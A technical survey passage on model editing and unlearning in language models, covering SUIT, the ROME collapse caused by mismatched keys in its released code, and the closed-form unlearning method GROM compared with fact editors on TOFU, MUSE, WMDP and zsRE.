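SUIT replaces k with k′ in AlphaEdit's formula. If AlphaEdit's own projector is close to the identity, a first, single edit is then a null-space edit with M = I − SSᵀ and a ridge term. SUIT can therefore be seen as a version of AlphaEdit that protects subject names instead of Wikipedia. In the worked example, the first coordinate holds 99% of the total squared strength, so SUIT would delete it and leave the other two.

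Measurements of the edited matrices show why this might help. Park and colleagues split the keys of test prompts into the shared part and the subject-specific part, then compared the squared shift the edit produces from the shared part alone with the squared shift it produces from the whole key.

| Prompt | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit's own prompt | 28% | 46% | 0.4% |
| A rephrasing | 29% | 47% | 0.4% |
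| A neighbouring subject | 68% | 81% | 2% |

So for neighbouring subjects, most of AlphaEdit's unwanted effect came through components that subjects share. The percentage was higher for AlphaEdit than for MEMIT, as one would expect if AlphaEdit's projector leaves most directions unchanged while MEMIT's inverse covariance reduces the weight on all heavily used directions. These percentages compare squared lengths, and the shifts from the two parts can reinforce or cancel each other, so the percentages don't split the total effect exactly.

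SUIT also restricts the value. The usual gradient search can move the running vector h in any direction. SUIT instead searches for two unit vectors, w₁ for the new answer and w₂ for the old one, and swaps the strengths of h along them:

shift = (h·w₂ − h·w₁)(w₁ − w₂)

If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, the swap is a reflection and leaves the length of h unchanged, so the shift can be at most twice as long as h. A penalty in the search pushes the two vectors toward being perpendicular. Park and colleagues also split an ordinary gradient-searched shift into the part lying in the plane of w₁ and w₂ and the rest. The part in the plane had only 24% of the squared length but gave the new answer an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the rest. The part in the plane is more efficient for its length, but the part outside it can also produce the answer.

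Under Park and colleagues' strict scoring, SUIT's specificity after 1,000 CounterFact edits was much higher than AlphaEdit's on all three models.

| Model | AlphaEdit, batches of 100 | SUIT, batches of 100 | AlphaEdit, one at a time | SUIT, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.0 | 74.2 | 16.5 | 71.9 |
| GPT-J | 49.0 | 67.7 | 48.7 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.4 | 72.3 | 40.1 | 72.0 |

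Generalisation stayed within about two points of AlphaEdit's in every case. Used alone, the restricted key and the restricted value each scored higher overall than AlphaEdit, so both contribute. On zsRE, Park and colleagues checked whether the edited Llama-3-8B began its answers to unrelated questions with the same token as before. It did for 51.9% of the questions after SUIT and 31.2% after AlphaEdit, so even SUIT changed the first token of almost half the answers.

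Deleting more of the shared part raised specificity further, but efficacy and generalisation eventually fell. Park and colleagues chose the 40% and 60% settings using the overall editing score itself, which may slightly favour SUIT in the comparison. A user with a single fact to change would need to choose the setting in advance by testing different values on other facts in the same model.

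## Single ROME edits that destroy a model

After a single ROME edit to record that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, GPT-J could no longer write coherent text. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives this example. Two other groups reported similar failures at about the same time.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found the problem while making long series of edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The models declined gradually, but sometimes a single edit broke them, and that edit did the same damage when it was the first one made to a fresh model. Gupta and colleagues called these disabling edits. On average, these edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, saw the same jumps in both models, mostly for the same facts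 and regardless of edit order.

### How perplexity exposed the failures

Yang and colleagues searched for these cases systematically. They applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of the model and measured its perplexity on 50 sentences, because running full benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long. To check that perplexity could substitute for the benchmarks, they used various edits to make 23 versions of each model, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000. Benchmark performance fell as perplexity rose. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000.

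By this standard, editing a single fact with ROME ruined GPT-2 XL in 77 of 21,919 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama2-7b in 21. The worst edit to each model reduced its accuracy to about chance on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, and to almost zero on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

| Model | Perplexity, before and after | PIQA accuracy | LAMBADA accuracy |
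|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8% → 52.7% | 44.6% → 0.0% |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4% → 51.9% | 61.4% → 0.0% |
| Llama2-7b | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5% → 50.9% | 68.1% → 0.1% |

Nearly all the prompts that ruined GPT-2 XL and GPT-J began with a subject that was a single common word, as in "Arthur is located in", "Minecraft, created by" and "Canada is a part of the". In the Llama2-7b cases, the subject usually ended in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr."

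Earlier evaluations had missed the problem partly because they reported averages, and fewer than 0.4% of the edits were affected. The usual specificity test could also misjudge individual edits. One edit to GPT-2 XL, about the maker of a product called Motion, raised perplexity to 6,275 but did not change the answer to the sampled unrelated question. Another, about Vanderbilt University, changed the unrelated answer but left perplexity normal. Efficacy scores did not reveal the damage either, because the disabling edits did produce the new answers.

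### Two keys in one formula

ROME's derivation uses only the prefix-averaged key k\*. The released code used a second key as well, which came from the prompt without any prefix. Call this bare key b. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code computed

Δ = (v\* − Wb) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ b)

The published formula has k\* in place of b in both positions, so its denominator is k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. If the key covariance C is invertible, both C and its inverse are positive definite, so this denominator is positive for every nonzero key. With two different keys, the denominator can be negative, or so close to zero that dividing by it makes the update enormous.

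The mixed formula still gives the right output for the bare prompt. Multiplying Δ by b cancels the denominator and leaves the residual v\* − Wb, so the edited matrix returns exactly v\* for b. For any other input x, the shift is the residual times (k\*ᵀC⁻¹x)/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹b), which can be huge. A disabling edit can therefore pass the efficacy test while ruining the model's other outputs.

Suppose, for example, that C is the identity, k\* = (3, 4), b = (4, −2.9), and the residual is (5, 0) for either key. The dot product of the two keys is then only 0.4.

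| Keys in the formula | Shift at b | Shift at k\* | Shift at (4, 3) | Size of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k\* throughout | 0.08 | 5 | 4.8 | 1.00 |
| b throughout | 5 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 1.01 |
| Both, as in the code | 5 | 312.5 | 300 | 62.5 |

In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently traced the failures to the same mismatch. They measured the numerator and denominator of the update separately and compared the collapse cases with 1,000 ordinary CounterFact edits.

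| Model | Cases | Size of numerator | Size of denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Normal | 79.91 | 9.60 |
| GPT-2 XL | Collapse | 168.55 | 0.04 |
| GPT-J | Normal | 88.69 | 12.78 |
| GPT-J | Collapse | 140.27 | 0.04 |
| Llama2-7b | Normal | 16.52 | 2.63 |
| Llama2-7b | Collapse | 4.57 | 0.01 |

Only the ratio matters, because rescaling C changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Dividing one average by the other suggests that the collapse updates to GPT-2 XL were about 500 times as large as normal ones. Almost all of this difference comes from the denominator. Gupta and colleagues had measured a similar factor, 400, from the weights.

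### Why the first token triggers it

For most prompts, the mixed formula does little harm because b and k\* are similar. They differ greatly when the subject is the first token. In models like GPT-2 XL, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Putting a prefix before "Canada" moves it to a later position, where its key resembles an ordinary key. ROME takes the key at the subject's last token, so a name with more than one token doesn't have this problem even at the start of a prompt.

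*KnowledgeDebugger* illustrates this with three new edits to GPT-2 XL. The edits with "Sri Lanka" at the start of the prompt and "Germany" in the middle caused no trouble. The edit with "China" at the start raised perplexity fiftyfold, and its denominator and update size were each about a factor of 1,000 away from their normal ranges.

Yang and colleagues checked that being first in the prompt caused the unusual keys. The first tokens of ordinary prompts had the same kind of keys as the collapse cases, and adding random text before the collapse prompts made their keys normal. In layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, the layer they edited, the keys of different first tokens were also close together, with an average distance of 0.578 from their common centre, compared with 13.895 for later tokens.

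The first token's position embedding, the vector that marks its place in the text, is only part of the cause. Giving the first token the second token's position embedding cut the average perplexity after collapse edits to GPT-2 XL from 19,878 to 1,398, but it barely helped GPT-J. The encoder of T5-3B, where the first token can attend to the whole text, showed no such difference between first and later tokens. This fits the explanation that the first token is unusual because it can attend only to itself, though the evidence comes from only one model with a different architecture.

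In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, which addresses a different question, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a single layer in many language models makes the first token's running vector hundreds of times larger. In later layers, this vector points in almost the same direction for every input. Their main example, Qwen3-4B, has no special start token, so this happens to the first real token of the text. The mixed formula could therefore be dangerous in newer models too, if they lack a start token and the edit comes after that layer.

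Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b put a special start token before every text, so the subject is never first. They did not collapse after the edits that had ruined GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but all three did when Yang and colleagues removed the start token. The keys of different first tokens were not unusually alike in these models, so a collapse doesn't require such similarity, and a sharp difference between b and k\* is enough to cause one.

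Hu and colleagues had offered another explanation, that ROME was editing the wrong layer for these facts. Causal tracing pointed to earlier layers, and their measurements suggested that editing a different layer would avoid the jump in the weights. The two-key explanation can account for this too, at least in GPT-2 XL, where first-token keys begin to differ from other keys only after layer 8, so an edit before that point would use two similar keys. Correcting the keys prevents the collapse without changing the layer, so the layer can't be the root cause.

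### The repair and its cost

Yang and colleagues' corrected version, C-ROME, uses k\* throughout. It prevented every collapse, but the edited model usually failed to produce the new answer on the same facts.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, unedited | 68.77 | 49.04 | 33.18 |
| Perplexity after ROME, collapse cases | 26,084.66 | 25,909.24 | 10,574.76 |
| Perplexity after C-ROME, collapse cases | 70.71 | 51.77 | 33.20 |
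| C-ROME efficacy, collapse cases | 5.19% | 30.59% | 18.65% |
| The same, with a prefix at test time | 100% | 100% | 91.27% |
| C-ROME efficacy, other facts | 96.16% | 99.77% | 91.95% |

The paper labels the edited perplexities as maxima but elsewhere gives a maximum of 179,186 for ROME on GPT-2 XL's collapse cases. The label may be wrong, though the model is useless at either perplexity.

The first row of the worked example explains the low efficacy. C-ROME writes the new value for k\*, and b receives almost none of the shift, so the model gives its old answer when the test prompt begins with "Canada". Adding one of the editing prefixes to the test prompt brings the key close to k\*, and the model gives the new answer. This is a workaround, since users would have to put extra text before any prompt that starts with the subject.

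Generalisation remained poor even with the prefix. On GPT-2 XL it rose only from 14.29% to 16.88%, compared with 41.88% for other facts. The first-token problem therefore doesn't fully explain why these facts are hard to edit. Many of the subjects are ambiguous words such as "Arthur", "Q" and "Revolution", which may make it harder for an edit to carry over to other wordings.

*Rebuilding ROME* reached the same correction in a different way. Its researchers made 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J and found a distinct group with unusually large updates. They found nothing in ROME's objective to explain this, so they examined the code. Their r-ROME uses k\* throughout, like C-ROME, while their p-ROME uses b throughout. The table gives the results for 5,000 separate edits to each model.

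| Model | Version | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Original code | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
| GPT-J | r-ROME | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-J | p-ROME | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 91.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Original code | 99.9 | 96.4 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | r-ROME | 99.0 | 95.8 | 76.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | p-ROME | 99.7 | 88.7 | 76.3 | 87.2 |

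The correction barely lowers editing performance on ordinary facts. It is less certain whether it improves specificity on GPT-J. The original code's score is 75.8 for both models, but Meng and colleagues reported 78.9 for GPT-J, so the 75.8 for GPT-J may be a copying error. p-ROME generalises less well on GPT-2 XL, which shows that the random prefixes help generalisation.

### The Llama2-7b cases

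The 21 failures on Llama2-7b remain partly unexplained. The immediate cause must again be a mismatch between the two keys, because the denominators were tiny and C-ROME prevented the collapse. But the first-token explanation doesn't apply, since a start token comes before the prompt, and the same edits did no harm to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Mistral-7b or Llama3-8b. Yang and colleagues did not investigate why a final full stop produces the mismatch, because the cases were so rare.

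Llama2-7b may give the first full stop in a text a special state, much as other models do with the first token. The full stop in "Jr." is the first one in the bare prompt, but often not when a prefix is added, because the example prefixes in *Rebuilding ROME* end in full stops. Comparing prefixes with and without full stops would test this.

### An error in the code and a limit of the method

An implementation error caused the collapse. The code divided by the product of two different keys, which ROME's published formula doesn't do, and correcting the code removes the failure. C-ROME's low efficacy has a deeper cause, because a rank-one edit built around one average key can't cover two contexts whose keys are nearly perpendicular.

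Closed-form editing can handle two such contexts by treating them as two examples. In the worked example, the pseudoinverse formula for several keys gives both b and k\* their full shift of 5, with an update of size 1.41. None of the three corrected versions gives both the full shift. In GPT-2 XL, such an edit would probably have unwanted effects, because the keys of different first tokens are so alike. Changing the answer for "Canada" at the start of a prompt might also shift the output for almost any other word there. Avoiding this requires separating nearly identical keys, which takes a large update.

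### Which editors inherit the problem

MEMIT's published formula avoids this error because it uses the same keys throughout. For a single fact, its denominator is λ + k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, which can't fall below λ. Gupta and colleagues broke a model with a series of MEMIT edits. When they started instead with the fact at which it had broken, the model survived. The lower bound on the denominator explains this more directly than their suggestion that MEMIT is more robust because it spreads an edit over several layers.

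MEMIT seems to share C-ROME's weakness on first-token subjects. Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit all 107 distinct facts from their collapse cases in sequence. GPT-2 XL ended with a harmless perplexity of 72.92, but only 23 of the edits succeeded. GPT-J and Llama2-7b collapsed within 60 edits, so a safe denominator doesn't prevent a series of such edits from collapsing a model.

AlphaEdit's formula also uses one set of keys and has a ridge term, so it avoids the division error. A ridge term alone would not make the mixed formula safe, because the product of the two keys can be negative, and adding λ could then bring the denominator closer to zero.

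EMMET, a batch version of ROME from *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, is closer to the original. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) explains that EMMET requires the edit to produce the exact new value for every fact in the batch. The solution replaces ROME's denominator with the matrix KᵀC⁻¹K, which is positive definite if the keys are linearly independent and the code uses the same K on both sides. An implementation that mixed averaged and bare keys would bring the problem back.

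The original ROME code also remains in use. EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods, offers ROME and r-ROME as separate options, and *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) tests them as separate editors. The collapse on "China" in *KnowledgeDebugger* came from EasyEdit's ordinary ROME, and switching to r-ROME returned every measurement to normal.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, also used EasyEdit's ROME, and one edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 21.8 million. They report that mean perplexity rose from 17.8 to 44.5 after single ROME edits, but only to 17.9 after a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits. A plain average over their thousands of ROME edits would be far above 44.5 if it included the 21.8 million result, so they must have left that result out or averaged differently. On LLaMA-3.2, perplexity rose only from 9.46 to 9.59. In comparisons on GPT-2 XL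 that use the old code, some of the damage attributed to ROME's method may therefore come from the mismatched keys.

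## Closed-form forgetting from many examples, compared with fact editors

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit require each fact as a subject, a relation and an answer. The text to be forgotten may instead be a folder of news articles or a series of novels. GROM (Gradient-free Rapid One-shot Machine-unlearning), which Batorski and colleagues introduced in August 2026, computes a closed-form edit from such text. "One-shot" refers to the single solve for each layer. The edit uses the tokens of a whole forget set, which is far more data than a single-sample edit has.

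### MEMIT's formula with different ingredients

GROM collects one set of keys from the forget set and another from the retain set. For a question and its answer, it takes a key at every position where the model is about to predict a token of the answer. For plain text, it can use every position. Let K_f hold the n_f forget keys, K_r the n_r retain keys, and D the wanted output shift for each forget key. GROM looks for the change Δ that minimises

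(w/n_r) ‖ΔK_r‖² + (1/n_f) ‖ΔK_f − D‖² + μ ‖Δ‖²

The first part penalises changes to the retained outputs, with a weight w. The second penalises missing the wanted shifts, and the third is the ridge penalty. Setting the gradient to zero gives

Δ = (1/n_f) D K_fᵀ A⁻¹, where A = (w/n_r) K_r K_rᵀ + (1/n_f) K_f K_fᵀ + μI

Because μ is positive, A always has an inverse and the solution is unique.

GROM solves for a change to W, so it avoids the erasure that the formula printed for STAMP would cause.

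The algebra is close to MEMIT's. Multiplying A by n_f turns GROM's solution into

Δ = D K_fᵀ (λC + K_f K_fᵀ + n_f μI)⁻¹

with λ = w n_f and C the key covariance of the retain set. This is MEMIT's formula with an extra ridge term. What distinguishes GROM is where it takes its keys, how it chooses the targets, and which text it protects.

### Targets and layers

MEMIT searches for each target by gradient descent, while GROM writes its targets down directly. To make a token less likely, it shifts the output against the direction that most directly raises that token's score:

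d = −β α u

Here u is the unit vector along the token's row in the language-model head, the final matrix that turns the running vector into a score for every possible token. The number β sets the strength of the edit. The specificity weight α limits suppression to tokens that are typical of the forget set:

α = max(0, 1 − share of retain tokens / share of forget tokens)

A word that makes up 1% of both sets gets a weight of 0. A name that makes up 0.2% of the forget tokens and 0.02% of the retain tokens gets 0.9. Batorski and colleagues rate edits with a score that counts forgetting and utility equally. Setting α to 1 everywhere lowered that score on all four tests that used this target. On news articles it fell from 55.5 to 42.1, compared with 40.5 for the unedited model.

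Suppressing words has little effect on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a letter. For these tests, GROM gives every forget key the same target, a fixed random vector of a chosen length, much as the training method RMU does.

GROM chooses layers for token suppression by measuring how much each feed-forward block directly adds to the scores of the forget tokens, then subtracting the same measure for the retain tokens. It picks the run of neighbouring layers with the highest average difference and edits them in order, collecting new keys after each edit. This selects the last four to six layers. On all four tests, the chosen run beat early layers, a random selection, and narrower and wider runs. On one test about invented authors, the combined score was 0.494 with early layers, compared with 0.790 for the chosen run.

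The retain weight w needs the most careful tuning. On a 1-billion-parameter model, setting it to zero reduced utility to zero, even with the ridge term in place, and setting it to 1,600 prevented most of the forgetting. Values between 50 and 200 worked well. Changing the ridge term by a factor of 100 moved the combined score by only 0.005. These results look like the reverse of Yang and colleagues' finding that AlphaEdit's ridge term provided nearly all the protection. A likely reason is that AlphaEdit's keys come from subject names, while GROM's come from every token of an answer, including ordinary words that also appear in retained answers.

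### What GROM forgets and what it damages

TOFU is a set of questions about invented authors. A model first learns all the authors and then must forget 5% or 10% of them. The natural comparison is with a model that never learned those authors. Forgetting is measured by ROUGE-L and two other scores. The probability score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives the old answer's tokens. Extraction strength is the share of the answer, counted from the end, that the model predicts correctly when given everything before each token.

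| Test and model | Method | ROUGE-L left | Probability left | Extraction left | Utility | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU-5%, Llama-2-7B | None | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.62 | – |
| TOFU-5%, Llama-2-7B | Never learned them | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.62 | – |
| TOFU-5%, Llama-2-7B | SimNPO | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 2.6 |
| TOFU-5%, Llama-2-7B | GROM | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.8 |
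| TOFU-10%, Llama-3.2-1B | None | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 | – |
| TOFU-10%, Llama-3.2-1B | Never learned them | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.59 | – |
| TOFU-10%, Llama-3.2-1B | SimNPO | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 2.5 |
| TOFU-10%, Llama-3.2-1B | GROM | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, trains the model to treat the forgotten answers as undesirable. GROM has the best combined score on both tests, but that score rewards a model for matching the right answers even less than the reference model does. An answer from someone who has never heard of an author will still share some words with the right answer, which is why the reference model has a ROUGE-L of 0.39. GROM's ROUGE-L of 0.05 on the same test suggests that it actively avoids the right answer.

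The unchanged utility score also hides some damage, because it is the harmonic mean of nine measures. On TOFU-5%, ROUGE-L fell from 0.93 to 0.72 on questions about real authors and from 0.98 to 0.83 on questions about retained invented authors, but higher scores for preferring right answers to wrong ones offset these drops.

To remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GROM edited a single matrix, at layer 8, in 0.2 minutes. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 73% to 29%, close to guessing among four options. Accuracy on the general MMLU test also fell, from 65% to 55%, which is a large loss for removing one subject. The best trained baselines lowered MMLU accuracy further, NPO to 51% and SimNPO to 44%, and each took over 20 minutes. The comparison leaves out RMU, the method whose target most resembles GROM's.

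MUSE tests how well models forget long texts. In the news version, Llama-2-7B must forget some BBC articles and retain the content of others. In the books version, ICLM-7B must forget the Harry Potter novels but retain the contents of a fan wiki about them. The arrows in the table show the change when Batorski and colleagues stored the weights at 4-bit precision.

| Corpus | Method | Verbatim copying | Knowledge to forget | Knowledge to keep |
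|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | None | 58.3 → 45.8 | 62.9 → 55.6 | 54.3 → 48.5 |
| News | Retrained without it | 20.8 → 19.7 | 33.3 → 36.5 | 53.8 → 47.7 |
| News | SimNPO | 2.3 → 38.7 | 44.8 → 48.2 | 39.7 → 47.4 |
| News | GROM | 15.7 → 13.5 | 24.0 → 22.8 | 26.4 → 20.9 |
| Books | None | 99.6 → 94.5 | 58.3 → 36.2 | 67.0 → 50.6 |
| Books | Retrained without it | 14.3 → 14.1 | 28.9 → 24.5 | 74.5 → 62.1 |
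| Books | SimNPO | 0.0 → 72.5 | 0.0 → 34.0 | 48.3 → 52.4 |
| Books | GROM | 2.4 → 2.9 | 36.9 → 29.4 | 65.6 → 45.1 |

At full precision, GROM did well on the books, where it lowered the score for knowledge the model should keep by less than two points. On the news, it cut that score by more than half, from 54.31 to 26.37. The edited model scored about as low on the articles it should have remembered as on those it should have forgotten, so the edit suppressed news knowledge in general.

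GROM still ranks first on both corpora because the combined score includes privacy leakage, which measures how well an attacker can tell the forgotten texts from texts the model never saw, relative to a retrained model. The ideal is zero, and GROM scored −3.8 on news and −0.2 on books. Without this measure, SimNPO would lead by 58.0 to 53.3 on news and by 74.1 to 73.0 on books. On news, leakage runs from about −99 before unlearning to above 100 after NPO, so some intermediate strength of unlearning is bound to give a score near zero. Using this score to find that strength requires a retrained model, which users of unlearning methods normally don't have.

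### Suppression near the output

Rounding the weights to 4 bits undid much of SimNPO's forgetting. Its verbatim copying of the novels rose from 0 to 72.5. Rounding also reversed some of its damage to retained knowledge. GROM's forgetting persisted after rounding, and Batorski and colleagues conclude that their edit removes the content from the weights, while fine-tuning only hides it.

The test supports only the conclusion that a large edit concentrated in four matrices can survive rounding that erases small changes spread over the whole model. It doesn't show whether the knowledge is still there. Suppose rounding leaves only multiples of 0.1. A weight that moves from 0.32 to 0.34 rounds to 0.3 both before and after, so the change is lost, while a move from 0.32 to 0.42 survives as a change from 0.3 to 0.4.

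Much of the model's knowledge of Harry Potter must remain after the edit. In the MUSE experiments, GROM changed only the feed-forward blocks of layers 28 to 31, so the running vectors below layer 28 are unchanged for any given text. They still contain whatever they contained about Harry Potter, and someone with access to the weights could read it there or remove the last blocks' contribution. Xu and colleagues' distinction between unlearning and suppression, which the STAMP section applied to refusals, applies here too.

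Token suppression also doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Shen and colleagues add a separate requirement, controllability, which means the model should state coherently that it can't answer. When asked for the date of a fictional contract, a model retrained without the contract made up a date, while the LUNAR model replied that it couldn't determine the date and named both companies. Matching a retrained model is therefore a different goal from refusing well, and GROM's scores don't measure the honesty or fluency of its replies.

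Shen and colleagues choose LUNAR's layer with the same goal. For each candidate layer, they use the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings to compare the model's replies with reference sentences, such as an apology for lacking the information. They subtract the replies' similarity to irrelevant reasons for refusing, such as danger, and pick the layer with the largest difference. They had previously tried raising the probability of "I" as the first word, but this sometimes produced strings of repeated "I"s.

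GROM's speed also casts doubt on Shen and colleagues' reason for training LUNAR instead of using their formula. They wanted to avoid the computation needed to invert a matrix. For Llama-2-7B, whose keys have 11,008 entries, the inversion takes about 1.3 trillion operations. A current graphics card does that in well under a second, and GROM completed four such solves in 0.3 minutes, including the runs needed to collect keys.

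### Which matrices a formula can control

A linear solve gives direct control only where the model uses a matrix's output unchanged, a limit that also affects STAMP's gate and up matrices. The down-projection and attention's output matrix meet this condition because they add their results directly to the running vector, and the language-model head meets it because it produces the token scores. An attention query, however, only influences which earlier tokens the model attends to.

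Batorski and colleagues tested this by editing five kinds of matrix, giving each the strongest target it allowed. The table lists combined scores, out of 1 for the first three tests and out of 100 for the last two.

| Test | None | Down-projection | Attention output | Attention value | Up-projection | Attention query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU-5% | 0.33 | 0.790 | 0.793 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
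| TOFU-10% | 0.40 | 0.747 | 0.706 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| WMDP | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| MUSE news | 40.5 | 55.5 | 52.0 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 40.9 |
| MUSE books | 47.8 | 76.2 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 62.9 | 52.4 |

The query edit did almost nothing on most tests, as expected. WMDP gives the cleanest comparison because every matrix had the same kind of target there. On that test, only the edits to the down-projection and the attention output had a noticeable effect.

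The exceptions are the value and up-projection matrices, which did nearly as well as the down-projection on TOFU-5% and moderately well on one or both MUSE tests. Their place in the network may explain this. Attention averages the value vectors over earlier tokens and multiplies the result by its output matrix, so if the attention weights stay the same, a shift in the values changes the running vector proportionally, though mixed across tokens. In a Llama model, the up-projection's output bypasses the nonlinearity, and the gate only rescales its entries, by different amounts for each token. An edit to either matrix can therefore work, but the formula no longer determines what reaches the running vector.

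### Is the comparison fair to fact editors?

On TOFU, Batorski and colleagues also tested four editors that work on facts:

| Editor | ROUGE-L left, 5% / 10% | Probability left, 5% / 10% | Extraction left, 5% / 10% | Utility, 5% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.18 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.63 | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.57 / 0.54 |
| MEMIT | 0.27 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.62 | 0.11 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.49 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.19 | 0.61 / 0.50 |
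| ZeroUnlearn | 0.20 / 0.08 | 0.20 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.51 / 0.44 |
| GROM | 0.05 / 0.22 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.62 / 0.60 |

All four editors used the same value search for each fact and GROM's retain covariance, according to the GROM paper, "so the rows differ only in the update rule". That may be true among those four, but it can't be true of GROM, which has no value search and takes a key at every answer token instead of one per subject. GROM and MEMIT share an update rule, so the gap between them must come largely from the keys, the targets and the layers.

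On TOFU-10%, all four editors left less of the old answer in the model's own replies than GROM did. They did worse than GROM on the other two forgetting measures, which give the model the old answer and check each token in turn. Suppose an edit makes the first token of a 30-token answer a thousand times less likely and leaves the rest certain. The model starts its reply differently and never reaches the old answer, but the geometric mean of the token probabilities falls only to about 0.79, and 97% of the answer remains extractable. AlphaEdit's scores on TOFU-5%, 0.77 and 0.92, are similar to these.

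Fact editors replace an answer, which only requires steering the reply, so the comparison tests them on something they were not designed to do. The result still matters to anyone who wants to use them for deletion, because an attacker who knows the start of a forgotten answer could get the rest.

The editors' speed raises another doubt. ROME took 0.4 minutes for the 400 questions in TOFU-10%, or 0.06 seconds each, while Meng and colleagues reported two seconds per edit for GPT-2 XL. Faster hardware and a smaller model explain part of the difference. The value search may also have been short, or shared among questions, which could have weakened the editors.

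The fact-editing benchmark zsRE seems to offer the editors a home advantage. Each run has to forget 50 facts, and the scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are averages over ten runs:

| Editor | Old answer, own prompt | Old answer, rephrased | Unrelated questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.82 | 32.23 | 28.12 |
| ROME | 32.80 | 32.17 | 28.05 |
| MEMIT | 32.32 | 31.17 | 28.01 |
| AlphaEdit | 29.59 | 29.90 | 27.80 |
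| ZeroUnlearn | 27.85 | 27.52 | 27.73 |
| GROM | 3.52 | 4.15 | 28.04 |

GROM's lead is very large, and it is just as large on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But ROME's scores are almost identical to the unedited model's, which is odd because ROME usually installs a new answer almost every time. *ZeroUnlearn*, which supplied the test code, has the same problem throughout. After ROME was supposed to have removed 1,000 CounterFact facts from Llama-3.2-3B, the old answers scored 21.90 instead of 22.10, and perplexity was 12.89 instead of 12.88. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, 2,000 ROME edits badly damaged Llama-3-8B. Since 1,000 edits had almost no effect, good or bad, the baseline was probably not working, perhaps because the code discarded the edits or applied them at an ineffective layer. ROME did suppress most answers on TOFU, where Batorski and colleagues set up the value search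 themselves. The zsRE figures are therefore not evidence against ROME.

ZeroUnlearn's zsRE scores, including the standard deviations, are identical to those in the ZeroUnlearn paper. Batorski and colleagues probably took the editors' rows from that paper. If so, the shared value search applies only to TOFU.

The test also suits GROM's edit unusually well. For zsRE, GROM edits only the language-model head, lowering the scores of the old answers' tokens. Like ROME, it takes the key at the last token of the subject. After an edit to a down-projection, attention can carry the change from the subject to the end of the question. A change to the language-model head affects only the prediction at the same position, because no layers follow it. In "Where was Marie Curie born?", the key comes from "Curie", but the model answers after the question mark, so the edit can reach the answer only by leakage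 between the two positions.

The retain keys also come from the ends of subject names, so they don't directly protect the positions where the model answers other questions. If the edit made the words of 50 old answers unlikely everywhere, the specificity score would barely change, because zsRE's unrelated questions mostly have other answers. Testing on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects would reveal this, because they share the old answer. Until someone runs that test, GROM's zsRE result could come from suppressing certain words as easily as from forgetting facts.

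### Deleting a direction from every output

ZeroUnlearn differs from the other editors in a way that its zsRE scores don't show. AlphaEdit's projector acts on keys, to protect certain inputs. ZeroUnlearn's projector acts on outputs, to delete what the matrix used to return for the forgotten facts. It replaces W with DW, where

D = P (N K_fᵀ + W K₀K₀ᵀ + W) Wᵀ (W (K_f K_fᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ + I) Wᵀ)⁻¹

K₀ holds preserved keys from Wikipedia, and N holds a neutral output for each forget key, such as the output for an end-of-text token. The projector P removes the directions of the old outputs WK_f. Without forget keys, everything after P would reduce to the identity.

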